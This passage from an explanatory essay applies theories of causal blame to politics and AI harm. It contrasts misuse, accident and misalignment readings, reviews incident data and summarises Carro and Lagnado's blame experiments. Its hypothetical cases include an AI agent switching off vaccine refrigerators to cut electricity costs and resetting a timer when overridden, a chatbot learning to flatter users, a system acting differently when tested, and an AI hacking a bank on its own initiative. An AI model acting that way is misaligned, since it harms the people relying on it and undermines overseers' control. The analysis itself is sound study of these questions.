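The relevant years for the tribal story are those when group 2 was out of power. These make up 0.7 of all years, and the government used the working policy in 0.5 of all years, so the believed chance is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.57. The real chance under the second and third platforms is zero.

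A false story can therefore win if enough people like the policy that comes with it. If the first platform's coalition has a total liking of 10 for its policy, the platform's support is 8. The tribal platform would need a total liking of 14 to match this, and the denial platform would need 20.

### Why no story wins for good

Eliaz and colleagues assume that a platform lasts only while no other would attract more support. They call the resulting long-run pattern an equilibrium. If people knew only the true story, the failing policy would never get any support, and governments would always choose the one that works. If people can also believe denial and tribal stories, platforms may alternate.

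Suppose a country has two parties and needs high taxes for good public services, but supporters of both parties prefer low taxes. The left's supporters rate high taxes 3 and low taxes 4, while the right's supporters rate them 2 and 6. In equilibrium, the left governs with high taxes and the true story half the time. The right governs with low taxes and a denial story a third of the time. The left governs with low taxes and a tribal story the remaining sixth of the time. If high taxes produce good services 80 per cent of the time, services are good only 40 per cent of the time.

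To see why, imagine that the left has long governed with high taxes, and services have usually been good. The right can say that services are good regardless of taxes, so people may as well pay less. The good record makes this denial story persuasive. Under low taxes the record gets worse, and the story becomes less convincing. But people still remember that services were good under the left, so the left can return to power on its reputation while keeping taxes low. That reputation fades too, and eventually only the true story offers much hope.

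False stories in the model depend on the past success of the policy they displace, so the working policy never disappears, however unpopular it is. If the public as a whole prefers the failing policy, the working policy is in place for at most a share of the time equal to total liking for the working policy divided by total liking for the failing one.

### Scapegoats and fragmentation

With more than two groups, in the tribal stories that survive in equilibrium, things go well when groups outside the coalition are out of power. A coalition gains nothing by crediting its own members, because the only groups whose presence could correlate with success are those willing to support either policy. Such groups end up in every government, so there are no years without them to compare.

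A coalition that excludes a group loses that group's support, but its remaining members can point to a better record, since the excluded group was usually out of power when the working policy was in use.

Eliaz and colleagues give an example in which a hawkish policy is needed for national security. The Right opposes the dovish policy, two factions of the Left oppose the hawkish one, and the Centre will accept either but prefers the dovish one. Suppose the Right and Centre have a combined liking of 5 for the hawkish policy, while the Centre has a liking of 6 for the dovish policy and each Left faction a liking of 2. The Right and Centre then govern together half the time and adopt the hawkish policy. A tenth of the time, the Centre governs alone and blames the whole Left. The rest of the time, the Centre governs with one of the Left factions, and together they blame the other. The two factions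 want the same policy, so the blamed faction has done nothing that its accusers don't also do.

Political fragmentation can reduce how often the working policy is used. Suppose the Left is divided by traits such as religion or education, and people can blame everyone on the Left who shares a particular trait. With the same total likings as before, the working policy is used 50 per cent of the time if one trait divides the Left, 36 per cent if two do, and 28 per cent if three do. When two or more traits divide the Left, the working policy is also used less often if polarisation shifts liking for the failing policy from the Centre to the Left.

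But having more possible scapegoats doesn't always do more damage. If people can blame any combination of groups, the working policy returns to 50 per cent. Coalitions then blame either the whole Left or all of it except one group. This leaves the coalitions small, and a small coalition needs a better record to get enough support. So the result on fragmentation depends on which groups people are used to talking about as a unit. The model takes this as given, although politicians work hard to change it.

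The model shows that false stories can survive among people who know the record and want the same outcome. It can't show how often this happens, partly because its denial stories are false by assumption. In reality, a government that blames a war abroad for high petrol prices is sometimes telling the truth.

### Testing a story with triangles

Charles and Kendall tested the main assumption behind these models, that people combine a causal story with real correlations and reach the wrong conclusion. They used coloured choices and meaningless symbols so that participants would have no prior opinions about the subject.

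Participants saw a table of past results with three columns. In the main version, these four rows were equally common.

| Choice | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Green | # | Off |
| Green | # | On |
| Blue | # | Off |
| Blue | Triangle | On |

Participants wanted Y to be on. Y is on half the time whether the choice is blue or green, so the choice doesn't affect Y. The triangle appears only when the choice is blue and Y is on, so it is a result of both.

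Some participants then read a "chain" story. It contained two true statements, that the triangle appears only with blue and that Y is always on when the triangle appears, along with advice to choose blue more often. This suggests the graph blue → triangle → on. Someone who believes it will reason that blue produces the triangle half the time, and that Y is then certain to be on. The other half of the time blue produces a #, and Y is on in one-third of all the rows with a #. The chance of success with blue therefore seems to be 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Green always produces a #, so its chance seems to be 1/3.

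The one-third figure is wrong for blue with a #, because Y is never on in those rows. The green rows bring the average up to one-third. But on the chain graph the choice affects Y only through the symbol, so someone who believes the graph has no reason to look at the colours separately.

Other participants read a "threat" story, in which the # was a danger that green could counteract. It included the claim that Y is always off when blue comes with a #, which is also correct. Someone who believes the # appears independently of the choice will expect blue to succeed only a quarter of the time and think green is better, so the same table can support opposite advice.

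### How far people's choices moved

Participants chose how often to pick blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. They could win a dollar if Y was on, but lost money for choosing anything other than 0.5, so 0.5 was the best answer. The formula predicts a choice of 0.75 for someone who fully believes the chain story and between 0.22 and 0.41 for someone who fully believes the threat story.

Among 1,527 online participants, average choices after the two stories differed by 0.18, about half the smallest gap the formula predicts. Results were similar among 103 students at the London School of Economics, most of them postgraduates. An earlier version of the paper, Charles and Kendall (2023), which covers the first 502 online participants, found that each story moved choices by about 0.10 from where they had started.

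It is less clear how much of this movement came from the causal story. Charles and Kendall also showed participants the chain story next to a table in which the three columns were unrelated, so anyone who checked could see the story was false. Even so, 47 per cent of the online participants moved in the direction it advised. After reading the story, people chose blue more often with the main table than with the unrelated one, by 0.07, but the gap was already 0.04 before they read any advice. The fit between the story and the table therefore added only about 0.03 on average.

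That average probably understates how much a story can influence people, because it includes people who would follow any advice and people who had already noticed the pattern. When Charles and Kendall removed everyone who had followed the false advice, the chain and threat stories still moved the remaining participants in opposite directions. Some people seem to follow the advice they are given, while others respond to what the table appears to show.

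The instruction "Choose BLUE more often than GREEN" worked nearly as well as the full chain story. Charles and Kendall think this is because many people find the chain for themselves. Half of the participants leaned towards blue before reading anything, twice as many as leaned towards green. When 201 other people wrote advice for future participants about the same table, 14.5 per cent described the chain and 2 per cent described the threat. The most common advice, from 37 per cent, was correct.

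The people who wrote chain stories mostly acted on them, and those who received their advice chose blue more often than those who received correct advice. The writers earned money when readers rated their advice as helpful, and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. A false causal story can therefore start and spread without a politician promoting it, although Stone's theory is mainly about people who have something to gain.

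The chain story also influenced people when following it made success less likely. In another table, green succeeded two-thirds of the time and blue one-third, but many participants who read the chain story chose blue more often than green.

These experiments come closer than the studies of television news to showing that an accepted cause changes the remedy people choose, because the researchers assigned the stories at random and people's choices affected their pay. However, each story also told readers what to do. A better test would describe the pattern without the advice and see whether people still drew the conclusion.

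### Believing two stories at once

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that when two stories compete, people adopt the more hopeful one. Charles and Kendall found instead that people compromise. The choices of participants who read both the chain and the threat story fell between those of participants who read only one. In the 2023 version, the average choice was consistent with people giving the chain story a weight of 0.53 and the threat story 0.47.

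An average like this could also arise if half the participants believed one story and half believed the other. To check, Charles and Kendall asked people how likely each story was to be true, and 92 per cent gave some probability to both. People also compromised between the chain story and a plain summary of the results that told them to choose 0.5. Correct figures reduced the effect of the false story but didn't remove it.

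The researchers then asked 200 Democrats and Republicans about real issues. On guns, for example, one story was that arming citizens puts guns in criminals' hands and makes the public less safe. The other was that it protects people from criminals who already have guns. Across ten issues, 94 per cent of answers gave some weight to both stories. Guns were the only issue on which the two parties clearly differed.

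This is weaker evidence of compromise than the result with triangles. The question was how often each story holds in the real world, and both stories about guns could easily be true, in different places or in the same place. But if people generally give weight to several stories, a politician doesn't have to defeat a rival's account. It may be enough to add a second cause and let the public settle on a view between the two, as cigarette companies did when they paid for research into heredity and air pollution.

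### What the models leave out

Eliaz and colleagues classify two common explanations of inflation, supply shocks and corporate greed, as denial stories because both direct attention away from government policy. In Stone's table they belong in opposite cells, since a supply shock is an accident, or at least nobody's plan, while a greedy company raises its prices on purpose. The model treats them as the same story because it has no variable for intent.

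A causal graph doesn't distinguish between most of Stone's categories. In the robodebt case, the same arrow runs from the officials' method of calculation to the wrongful debts whether the officials wanted those debts, foresaw them or never thought about them. The arrow is enough to work out that scrapping the calculation would end the wrongful debts, but not to decide whether anyone should lose their job.

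The difference partly reflects how economists and political scientists define a narrative. Brzezinski's *Political Narratives of Blame* quotes definitions from both. The economists define a narrative as a causal model that connects actions to consequences, while the political scientists emphasise how a story assigns responsibility and blame.

Evidence from the US Congress suggests that blame has an effect that the parties' records alone can't explain. With only two parties, "things go well when we are in power" and "things go well when they are out" refer to the same years, so in the model the two claims attract equal support. But Bilotta and colleagues found that politicians' tweets assigning blame brought in more donations than those claiming credit. This may be because donors think the other side means harm, although the study didn't measure intent.

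The models also simplify Stone's account of how people choose a cause. In them, a tribal story is false because who governs matters only through the policy. But in a dispute like the one over the famine, both sides name a real cause, and data on past results would not settle which one to blame.

Support in the model depends on how hopeful people are about the outcome and how much they like the policy. The model therefore leaves out someone who backs a party because she wants the culprits punished and doesn't expect her own life to improve. Adding a motive to the graph, as a cause of the decision that led to the harm, would be easy but wouldn't fix this. It could improve the graph's predictions, though, because an official who was careless might stop when warned, while one who wanted the harm might look for another way to cause it.

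## Misuse, accident and misalignment as causal stories

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm, people usually explain it with one of three causal stories. In the misuse story, a person used the system to do something harmful or forbidden. In the accident story, a failure in design, testing or operation caused a harm nobody wanted. In the misalignment story, the system pursued goals or chose means that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

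Suppose a pharmacy chain lets an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, run the heating and cooling in its warehouse, and asks it to cut the electricity bill. Staff later find the refrigerators off and a large stock of vaccines spoiled. This would be misuse if a manager with a grudge told the agent to switch the refrigerators off, and an accident if a broken sensor reported that they were empty. It would be misalignment if the agent had correct information about the vaccines and switched the refrigerators off anyway, because that cut the bill fastest.

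An accident, in which an agent fails at its task, can look the same from outside as a misalignment, in which the agent succeeds at a task that nobody meant to give it.

### Where the three readings came from

People worried about misalignment before it had that name. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a job to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make sure its purpose is the one they really want.

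The technical use of "accident" owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, which defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going round it, or switch off its own vision if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess. The paper classed both as accidents, but many researchers would now call them misalignment, since the robot is good at earning its reward and the trouble lies in what the designers chose to reward.

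The 2016 definition also implies that designers bear some blame, because if the harm comes from poor design, a designer could have done better. Most of these accidents are therefore inadvertent in Stone's sense, since her accidental cell is for harms that nobody could have prevented.

By the end of the 2010s, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the remedies that went with each. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing AI research before publication and keeping powerful systems away from those who would abuse them. People worried about accidents wanted systems to be more interpretable, so that humans could understand their behaviour, and more robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation would not lead to catastrophe.

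Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the misuse and accident approaches covered only the last step before the harm, meaning the person who abused the system or the system that went wrong. They added structural risk, in which AI changes circumstances and incentives so that even careful, well-meaning people may do harm. They also noticed that people studying misuse drew on fields such as biotechnology, where the same discovery can cure or kill, while people studying accidents turned to engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to bring in social scientists and historians. Stone would have expected this, since both men worked in political science and a causal story gives authority to the people who could fix the problem, but they may still be right about who is needed.

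The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, groups risks under three headings. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which no one can direct what a system does. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

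Misalignment has no heading of its own. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, much as the cleaning robot came under accidents in 2016. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers, describes malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". That description fits a broken sensor better than an agent that performs the wrong task very well.

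"Malicious use" is also narrower than misuse. A nurse who gets a chatbot to break its rules and write prescriptions in the hope of helping patients is misusing it without malice. But ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls the category "misuse" in its summary.

The headings classify harms by different criteria. "Malicious use" depends on what a person intended, "malfunctions" on how the system behaved, and "systemic risks" on how widely the harm spreads. A scam could count as both malicious use and a malfunction if it went further than the scammer wanted because the agent running it could not be stopped.

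### The three readings in Stone's table

At least three parties can be blamed for an AI harm: the user who gave the instruction, the developer who built and released the system, and the system itself. In the warehouse case, the users are the pharmacy chain and its staff. As with the gas leak, the same event can belong in different cells for different parties.

If the manager ordered the agent to spoil the vaccines, the cause is intentional for the manager, who wanted the loss, and mechanical for the agent, which only carried out the manager's purpose. The developer can say that someone else's deliberate act came between its product and the harm. By Hart and Honoré's account, people are reluctant to trace causes back past such an act. But if one sentence was enough to make the agent destroy medicine, a critic can say that the developer left the safeguards weak, and the cause is then inadvertent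 for the developer. A developer with millions of users also knows that some of them will abuse the product, so a critic can also argue that it took a calculated risk.

If the cause was a broken sensor, the event is an accident in the AI sense but not in Stone's. The developer should perhaps have tested the agent with faulty sensors, and the chain should perhaps have fitted an alarm that didn't depend on the agent. Stone would class both omissions as inadvertent causes. Yet either party could call the event an accident and hope the public takes that to mean nobody was at fault.

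People who work on AI risk disagree about whether the word "accident" suggests that nobody is to blame. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post about risks to human survival, started an argument about this. One reader took its point to be that a catastrophe could easily come from negligence, which falls somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. He agreed that the word does suggest nobody is to blame when the subject isn't a product or technology that somebody has released. If so, whether people hear blame in "accident" may depend on whether they think of AI as a product that companies sell or as a force of history.

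Misalignment is the hardest reading to place, because the system can go in three different cells.

The first possibility is mechanical cause. Stone's definition includes things "trained by humans to produce certain consequences", which seems to describe a modern AI system exactly. But HSToday, a homeland security publication, points out that nobody programs these systems in the usual sense. Developers give a system an objective, and the system develops its own strategy for meeting it. The objective may be wrong, or the system may learn it wrongly.

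So it matters which consequences somebody wanted. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and lonely users stay up all night with it. The company got what it asked for, as the officials did with robodebt, and the cause is mechanical. Now suppose the company rewards the chatbot for answers that users rate highly, hoping to make it accurate, but it learns to flatter them instead. The chatbot did what its training rewarded but not what anyone intended, so the cause is better described as the developer's inadvertence.

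The story can also present the system as a machine that has run amok, which makes the cause accidental. This version suits a developer, but it has become harder to tell convincingly because researchers have been publishing warnings about misaligned systems for years. A developer could fairly say that it didn't foresee this particular behaviour, but hardly that it had no reason to expect anything of the kind.

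Finally, people may think the system has purposes of its own. On this account, the agent meant to lower the bill and accepted the loss of the vaccines, so the cause is intentional. The table applies each of these causal stories to the warehouse.

| Reading | Actor | Kind of cause | Story | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | User | Intentional | The manager wanted the vaccines to spoil | Prosecution, loss of access |
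| Misuse | Developer | Inadvertent | The developer left the safeguards weak | Stronger safeguards, damages for negligence |
| Misuse | AI system | Mechanical | The agent carried out the manager's order | Design that makes it refuse such orders |
| Accident | User | Inadvertent | The chain relied on the agent with no separate alarm | Staff training, human checks |
| Accident | Developer | Inadvertent | The developer never tested broken sensors | Testing standards, inspection |
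| Accident | AI system | Accidental | A freak fault confused the agent | Insurance, backup equipment |
| Misalignment | User | Inadvertent | The chain gave a careless instruction and too much authority | Narrower permissions |
| Misalignment | Developer | Inadvertent | The developer rewarded the wrong thing in training | Better training methods, tests before release |
| Misalignment | AI system | Mechanical | The agent did what somebody trained it to do | A new objective, scrutiny of whoever chose the old one |
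| Misalignment | AI system | Accidental | The agent ran out of control | Means of shutting it down, emergency plans |
| Misalignment | AI system | Intentional | The agent pursued a purpose of its own | Monitoring, confinement |

Whether a harm is read as misuse, accident or misalignment, the developer's part in it is an inadvertent cause. Only the kind of carelessness differs, and with it the remedy, so a critic can hold the developer responsible without proving which reading is correct. But the developer can also blame a malicious user in the first case, a freak fault in the second and a misaligned model in the third.

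The table leaves out cases where the developer's own conduct is intentional. A company that builds a tool for making fraudulent documents and sells it to criminals has itself misused AI. A company that learns its agent spoils vaccines and keeps selling it has moved at least some way from inadvertence towards intent, for the same reasons the cigarette manufacturers did.

### The MIT repository's version

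*The AI risk repository*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain, sorts risks in a way that resembles Stone's. It records intent separately from the entity responsible (human, AI or other), and also records timing (before or after the system's release). A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome "from pursuing a goal".

The researchers' March 2026 account covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and they were able to code 1,480 of these risks by cause. The documents attributed 42 per cent of the coded risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. They presented 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and left the rest unclear. They placed about 62 per cent after release and 13 per cent before it. These figures describe what people have written about, so a risk that many documents mention counts many times,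 however rarely it happens.

Reports of actual harm look different. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, has applied the same categories to 988 incidents.

| | Risks in published documents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 42% | 71% |
| Caused by humans | 38% | 28% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| After release | 62% | 97% |

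Other counts put the intentional share higher. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* puts it at 51 per cent of about 1,200 incidents, a total inferred from its other figures. Malicious actors accounted for 35 per cent of incidents overall and 57 per cent of those from 2025, and most of their incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the intentional share has been rising, while the share due to systems that weren't capable or robust enough has fallen. People may be misusing AI more often as it gets better. Reporters may also be more interested in covering a faked video of a politician than a faulty forecast.

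Crossing entity with intent produces four categories much like Stone's. Harm that a human causes intentionally fits her intentional category, and harm that a human causes unintentionally fits her inadvertent one. Harm that an AI system causes unintentionally could be accidental, or it could result from the developer's inadvertence. Harm that an AI system causes intentionally is harder to classify, because the definition of intent doesn't specify whose goal it refers to. The cause is mechanical if the goal was a person's, but if the goal was the system's, the cause is intentional in a sense that Stone didn't consider.

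At least 127 of the 988 incidents fall in the difficult box, where an AI entity is combined with intent, because 416 incidents are intentional and only 289 have a human or "other" as the entity. Many of the reports involve fraud and faked images, so most of these incidents are probably cases in which a person had the purpose and the system carried it out, which is mechanical cause in Stone's sense. The database's own example of intent, a system that somebody has programmed to deceive, supports this reading. But the totals alone cannot show how many of these incidents involve a system with an aim that nobody gave it.

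The human category, by contrast, covers too much. It includes developers who choose poor training data, developers who design systems to do harm, and users who abuse sound systems. Timing does little to separate these cases because nearly every incident counts as occurring after release, even if the mistake that led to it happened during design. Anyone who wanted to know how often developers are at fault would have to reread the reports.

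Language models coded the incidents, so the initiative has begun to check their work. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with a background in AI research classified ten incidents separately and then settled their differences. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the causal categories, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two people had at first matched each other. Ten incidents is a very small sample. Agreement also isn't quite the same as being right, because coders have to choose one entity as the main cause, and when there are several real causes, their choice depends partly on what they consider normal.

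The choice affects policy. *The AI risk repository* suggests that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements, and risks from AI systems with technical standards. Stone describes this step from cause to remedy, and William Haddon's objection to it applies here as well as to cars. People cause scams, but a technical standard that made faked voices easy to detect might prevent more of them than training would. The repository's researchers accept that many risks come from people and systems together, and that their categories simplify this.

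A small change in wording alters the causal story in the repository's description of misalignment. In the published paper, humans may introduce misaligned behaviour during design, "and" it "may result in" a system using dangerous capabilities such as deception. The current web version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has "or may result from" instead. In the paper, a human error can lead to the system's deception, while on the website the deception is a separate possible cause of the misalignment. The change may be only an editing slip, but a court would care a great deal which account was true.

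### Whether a purposeful machine needs its own cell

Stone's table includes two kinds of machine, those that do what their designers wanted and those that run amok. A system that plans how to reach a goal nobody gave it fits neither category. Suppose the staff switch the refrigerators back on, and the agent responds by changing the timer so that they switch off at night. Nobody chose this behaviour, so the cause isn't mechanical. But it would be strange to call the action unguided, because the agent changed its method to get the same result.

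The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to take such talk of purposes seriously without deciding whether machines have minds or feelings. He argued in 1971 that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It is justified when it predicts better than the alternatives.

The stance also affects the remedy. An engineer who thinks the agent has malfunctioned will look for the broken part, and can expect the trouble to stop once she replaces it. An engineer who thinks the agent is pursuing a low bill will expect it to find another way to get one, perhaps by turning off the fire alarm, so she will want to change the goal or limit what the agent can reach. Someone who classified both cases as machines running amok would miss that they call for different remedies.

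One objection is that Stone's table already has a place for the story. She classifies what people say about a harm, so a story can belong in the intentional cell even if the actor had no such intention. Villagers who blame a cow's death on a witch's curse are telling an intentional story, though no witch did anything. The claim that an AI agent wanted to spoil the vaccines can go in the same cell, whether or not it is true.

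This works for sorting claims but creates a problem for remedies. When a cause is intentional, there is ordinarily somebody who can be punished or made to pay. An AI agent has no savings and cannot go to prison, and its developer might delete it and later restore it from a copy. The system would have purposes, as a culprit does, but no liability. That is a good reason to mark such cases separately, but it is also why many people distrust the idea.

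One worry is that blaming the AI system will protect the company. On Stone's account, blaming someone else is usually a weak defence because the other party will dispute the charge. An AI system is unusually convenient to blame because it has no lawyer and no reputation of its own to defend. In a 2024 study by Joo, cited in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people who saw a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. This is evidence that the defence could work, but it doesn't show that any company has escaped liability by using it.

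In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The next year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. One of them, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, saw the proposal as a way for manufacturers to avoid their responsibilities. The Commission did not adopt it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal also rejected what it took to be an airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

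People can often be held legally responsible for harm even when a purposeful actor comes between them and it, contrary to what the worry assumes. A tiger has purposes of its own, but in English and American law its keeper is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful he was. People under someone's control are a closer comparison. In 1962 seven boys escaped from custody on an English island, allegedly while their guards were in bed, and damaged a yacht. Although the boys acted deliberately, the House of Lords held in 1970 that the Home Office, which was responsible for the guards, could be liable to the yacht's owners, because careless guarding was likely to lead to just this kind of damage.

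A company that blames harm on its system's own aims also admits that it released something with aims it hadn't chosen and couldn't control, which reflects worse on it than a faulty sensor would. Critics of AI companies tell much the same story to demand stricter rules. Whether the story helps or hurts the company depends on whether people stop tracing causes at the system or go on to ask who released it.

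On balance, Stone's table doesn't need a fifth cell. The dispute confuses two questions that Gusfield's distinction between causal and political responsibility separates. The first is whether the system's behaviour followed a goal, which matters to the engineer who has to prevent a recurrence. The second is who should pay for the vaccines, and a yes to the first doesn't settle it. An investigator who records each party separately can classify the agent as purposeful, the developer as negligent and the chain as blameless, and then charge the developer for the vaccines.

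The engineer's question is also easier to investigate for a machine than for a person. Nobody can rerun the day the plant manager skipped the inspection to see what he would have done if he had known less. An investigator with a copy of the agent can run the same weekend a thousand times. She can remove the information about the vaccines, make electricity free or block the switch for the refrigerators, and see what changes. If the agent spares the refrigerators whenever electricity is free, and finds another way to save power whenever she blocks the switch, then it is useful to describe the agent as having a goal. The method can fail, because a system may behave differently if something in the setting marks it as a test. It also requires a copy of the agent, which the developer has and may not want to share.

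### Structural risk as a complex cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risks belong with Stone's complex causes, because no single actor is in control. One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but some historians think they contributed to the war, because mobilising by rail required quick, all-or-nothing decisions that were hard to reverse.

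Their main AI example concerns nuclear weapons. A country is less likely to suffer a nuclear attack if it could still strike back. AI might help an enemy find the country's hidden missiles and submarines by processing far more data from sensors. A government that feared this might decide in a crisis to strike first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then have helped cause a war even though no AI system malfunctioned or took part in it.

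This is close to what Stone calls a systemic explanation, though hers is about parts that interact in ways nobody can foresee. In the nuclear example, everyone may foresee the danger, but each government's sensible response to it makes the others less safe. This kind of competition doesn't fit neatly under Stone's institutional or historical explanations either, so if her theory needs an addition for AI, competition may be a better candidate than the purposeful machine.

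Structural risk also differs slightly from the systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because "structural" describes a cause, while the report uses "systemic" to describe harm to society at large. Lost jobs could count as both. But if competition forced a rushed release that killed one person, the harm would have a structural cause without being systemic. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a structural explanation for a fatal self-driving car crash in 2018, which they trace past the car's software to pressures on the engineers.

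Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural causes by asking whether changing one person's behaviour would greatly reduce the chance of harm. It could in cases of misuse or accident, where that person might be the criminal or the engineer. If the cause is structural, the risk would stay about the same, because somebody else would do the same thing. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

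The test is useful because a structural story can fail it. An AI company that rushes out a new system may say that if it had waited, a rival would have released something just as dangerous. With fifty rivals, this is probably true. But if the company has only two rivals and is well ahead of both, waiting might have made a real difference, and the structural story is then an excuse. Shah, commenting on the word "accident", made a similar complaint about "structural", saying it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

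Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful than Stone about what reformers can do with a complex cause. Within a country, they say, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once. No such authority exists between countries, but governments have sometimes changed incentives by agreement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer.

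Both agreements succeeded at first by picking something narrow out of a complex problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit a certain kind of missile defence without agreeing on why they were in an arms race, and the treaty lasted until the Americans withdrew in 2002. The Montreal Protocol restricted a list of chemicals that relatively few companies made. In each case governments could say what they were limiting and check whether others had complied. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha was similarly specific when it found that one department should not have been doing two jobs together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that any such arrangement for AI would require, among other things, agreement on where to draw lines and technical means of monitoring them. Inspectors might be able to count the advanced chips that AI companies compete to buy, though they can't count "competition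 between AI companies" itself.

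## How people divide the cause of AI harm among user, system and developer

Experiments have begun to show how people divide the cause of an AI harm among the user, the developer and the system, and how much a small change in the story affects that division.

Carro and Lagnado tested this with several versions of a story about a bank hacking. Participants recruited online in the UK and the US rated each party from 0 to 100 as a cause of the loss. They also rated how much each party was to blame, how well it could have foreseen the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without it.

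### Who gave the order and who chose the method

In the first study, fifty people read that a man called Henry Brown had asked a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". Brown didn't mention crime. The AI chose to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which cost the bank and its customers millions of dollars. On average, readers rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 as causes of the loss.

The second study compared three versions, each with just over fifty readers. In one, Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts, which is misuse. Readers rated Brown 82 and the AI 62. Another version repeated the vague request from the first study, which is closer to misalignment, and readers rated the AI higher, at 80, and Brown at 51. In the last version, the AI also chose the goal. Brown mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI worked out that money would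 bring it influence and hacked the bank without being asked. The ratings hardly changed, at 78 for the AI and 48 for Brown.

Having the AI choose the method seems to have mattered a good deal, but having it choose the goal as well seems to have made very little difference. If so, someone trying to blame an AI system doesn't have to persuade people that it wants power. But each version had so few readers that the study could have missed a modest difference.

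The result for misuse is surprising because, in an earlier experiment with two human culprits, people generally thought the one who carried out the crime was more of a cause than the one who ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human accomplice to be able to refuse, but think an AI has little choice. Readers who thought this way were treating the AI much like what Stone calls a mechanical cause.

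The stories also gave readers much of the interpretation. They described Brown as "malicious" when he ordered the hacking, and said that the AI "took the initiative" when he didn't. In a real dispute, the two sides would argue over these descriptions. The experiments therefore show how people divide the cause once they accept an account of who decided what, but not which account they would accept.

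### When the human and the AI change places

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of Brown and the AI. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did, 78 readers rated Brown 84 and the AI 56 as causes. Readers therefore saw Brown as the main cause whether he gave the order or carried it out.

When the AI told Brown only to "generate money quickly" and he thought of the hacking himself, another 82 readers rated his responsibility at 93 and the AI's at 27. When Brown had given the same instruction and the AI had thought of the hacking, readers had rated the AI at 80 and Brown at 51. In both roles, readers held the human more responsible than the AI for the same conduct.

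This fits the idea that people think humans are freer than machines, but the reversed stories are odd. In them, investigators conclude that the AI wanted to fund its own political campaign. Few readers will have used a chatbot that gives its users orders, and some may not have believed that Brown was acting on the AI's instructions.

### Adding a developer and dividing the machine

The last two studies added more actors to the story. One added the developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to do proper security tests, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. The other study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool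 that carried it out.

| Who appears in the story | User ordered the hacking | AI chose to hack |
|---|---|---|
| User and AI | User 82, AI 62 | User 51, AI 80 |
| User, AI and developer | User 86, AI 54, developer 78 | User 38, AI 73, developer 82 |
| User and a two-part AI | User 89, model 52, tool 57 | User 25, model 69, tool 78 |

The responsibility ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so readers could give more to one party without taking any from another. Even so, when the AI chose to hack, Brown's rating fell from 51 to 38 once the story included a developer, and to 25 once the AI had two parts. When Brown had ordered the hacking, neither change lowered his rating.

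Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduces the responsibility people assign to the user but not to the AI. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The rating for Brown, the user, fell by 13 points and the AI's by 6. Only Brown's fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the two falls was not significant. Adams's bison experiment had the same problem. It is safer to say that when a developer is careless, people assign somewhat less responsibility to an innocent user, and perhaps slightly less to the AI.

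There is better evidence that dividing the AI into two parts helps the user, because in that study Brown's rating fell significantly more than the AI's. The gap may be larger than Carro and Lagnado report. They give the AI's new rating as 69, the average of its two parts, but 69 is the model's rating alone. The average is about 74, so the AI's rating fell by about 6 points and Brown's by 26.

Both comparisons use readers from the second study as the baseline, and Carro and Lagnado recruited the later readers separately. The later groups were about eight years older on average, so some of the change could be due to differences between the groups.

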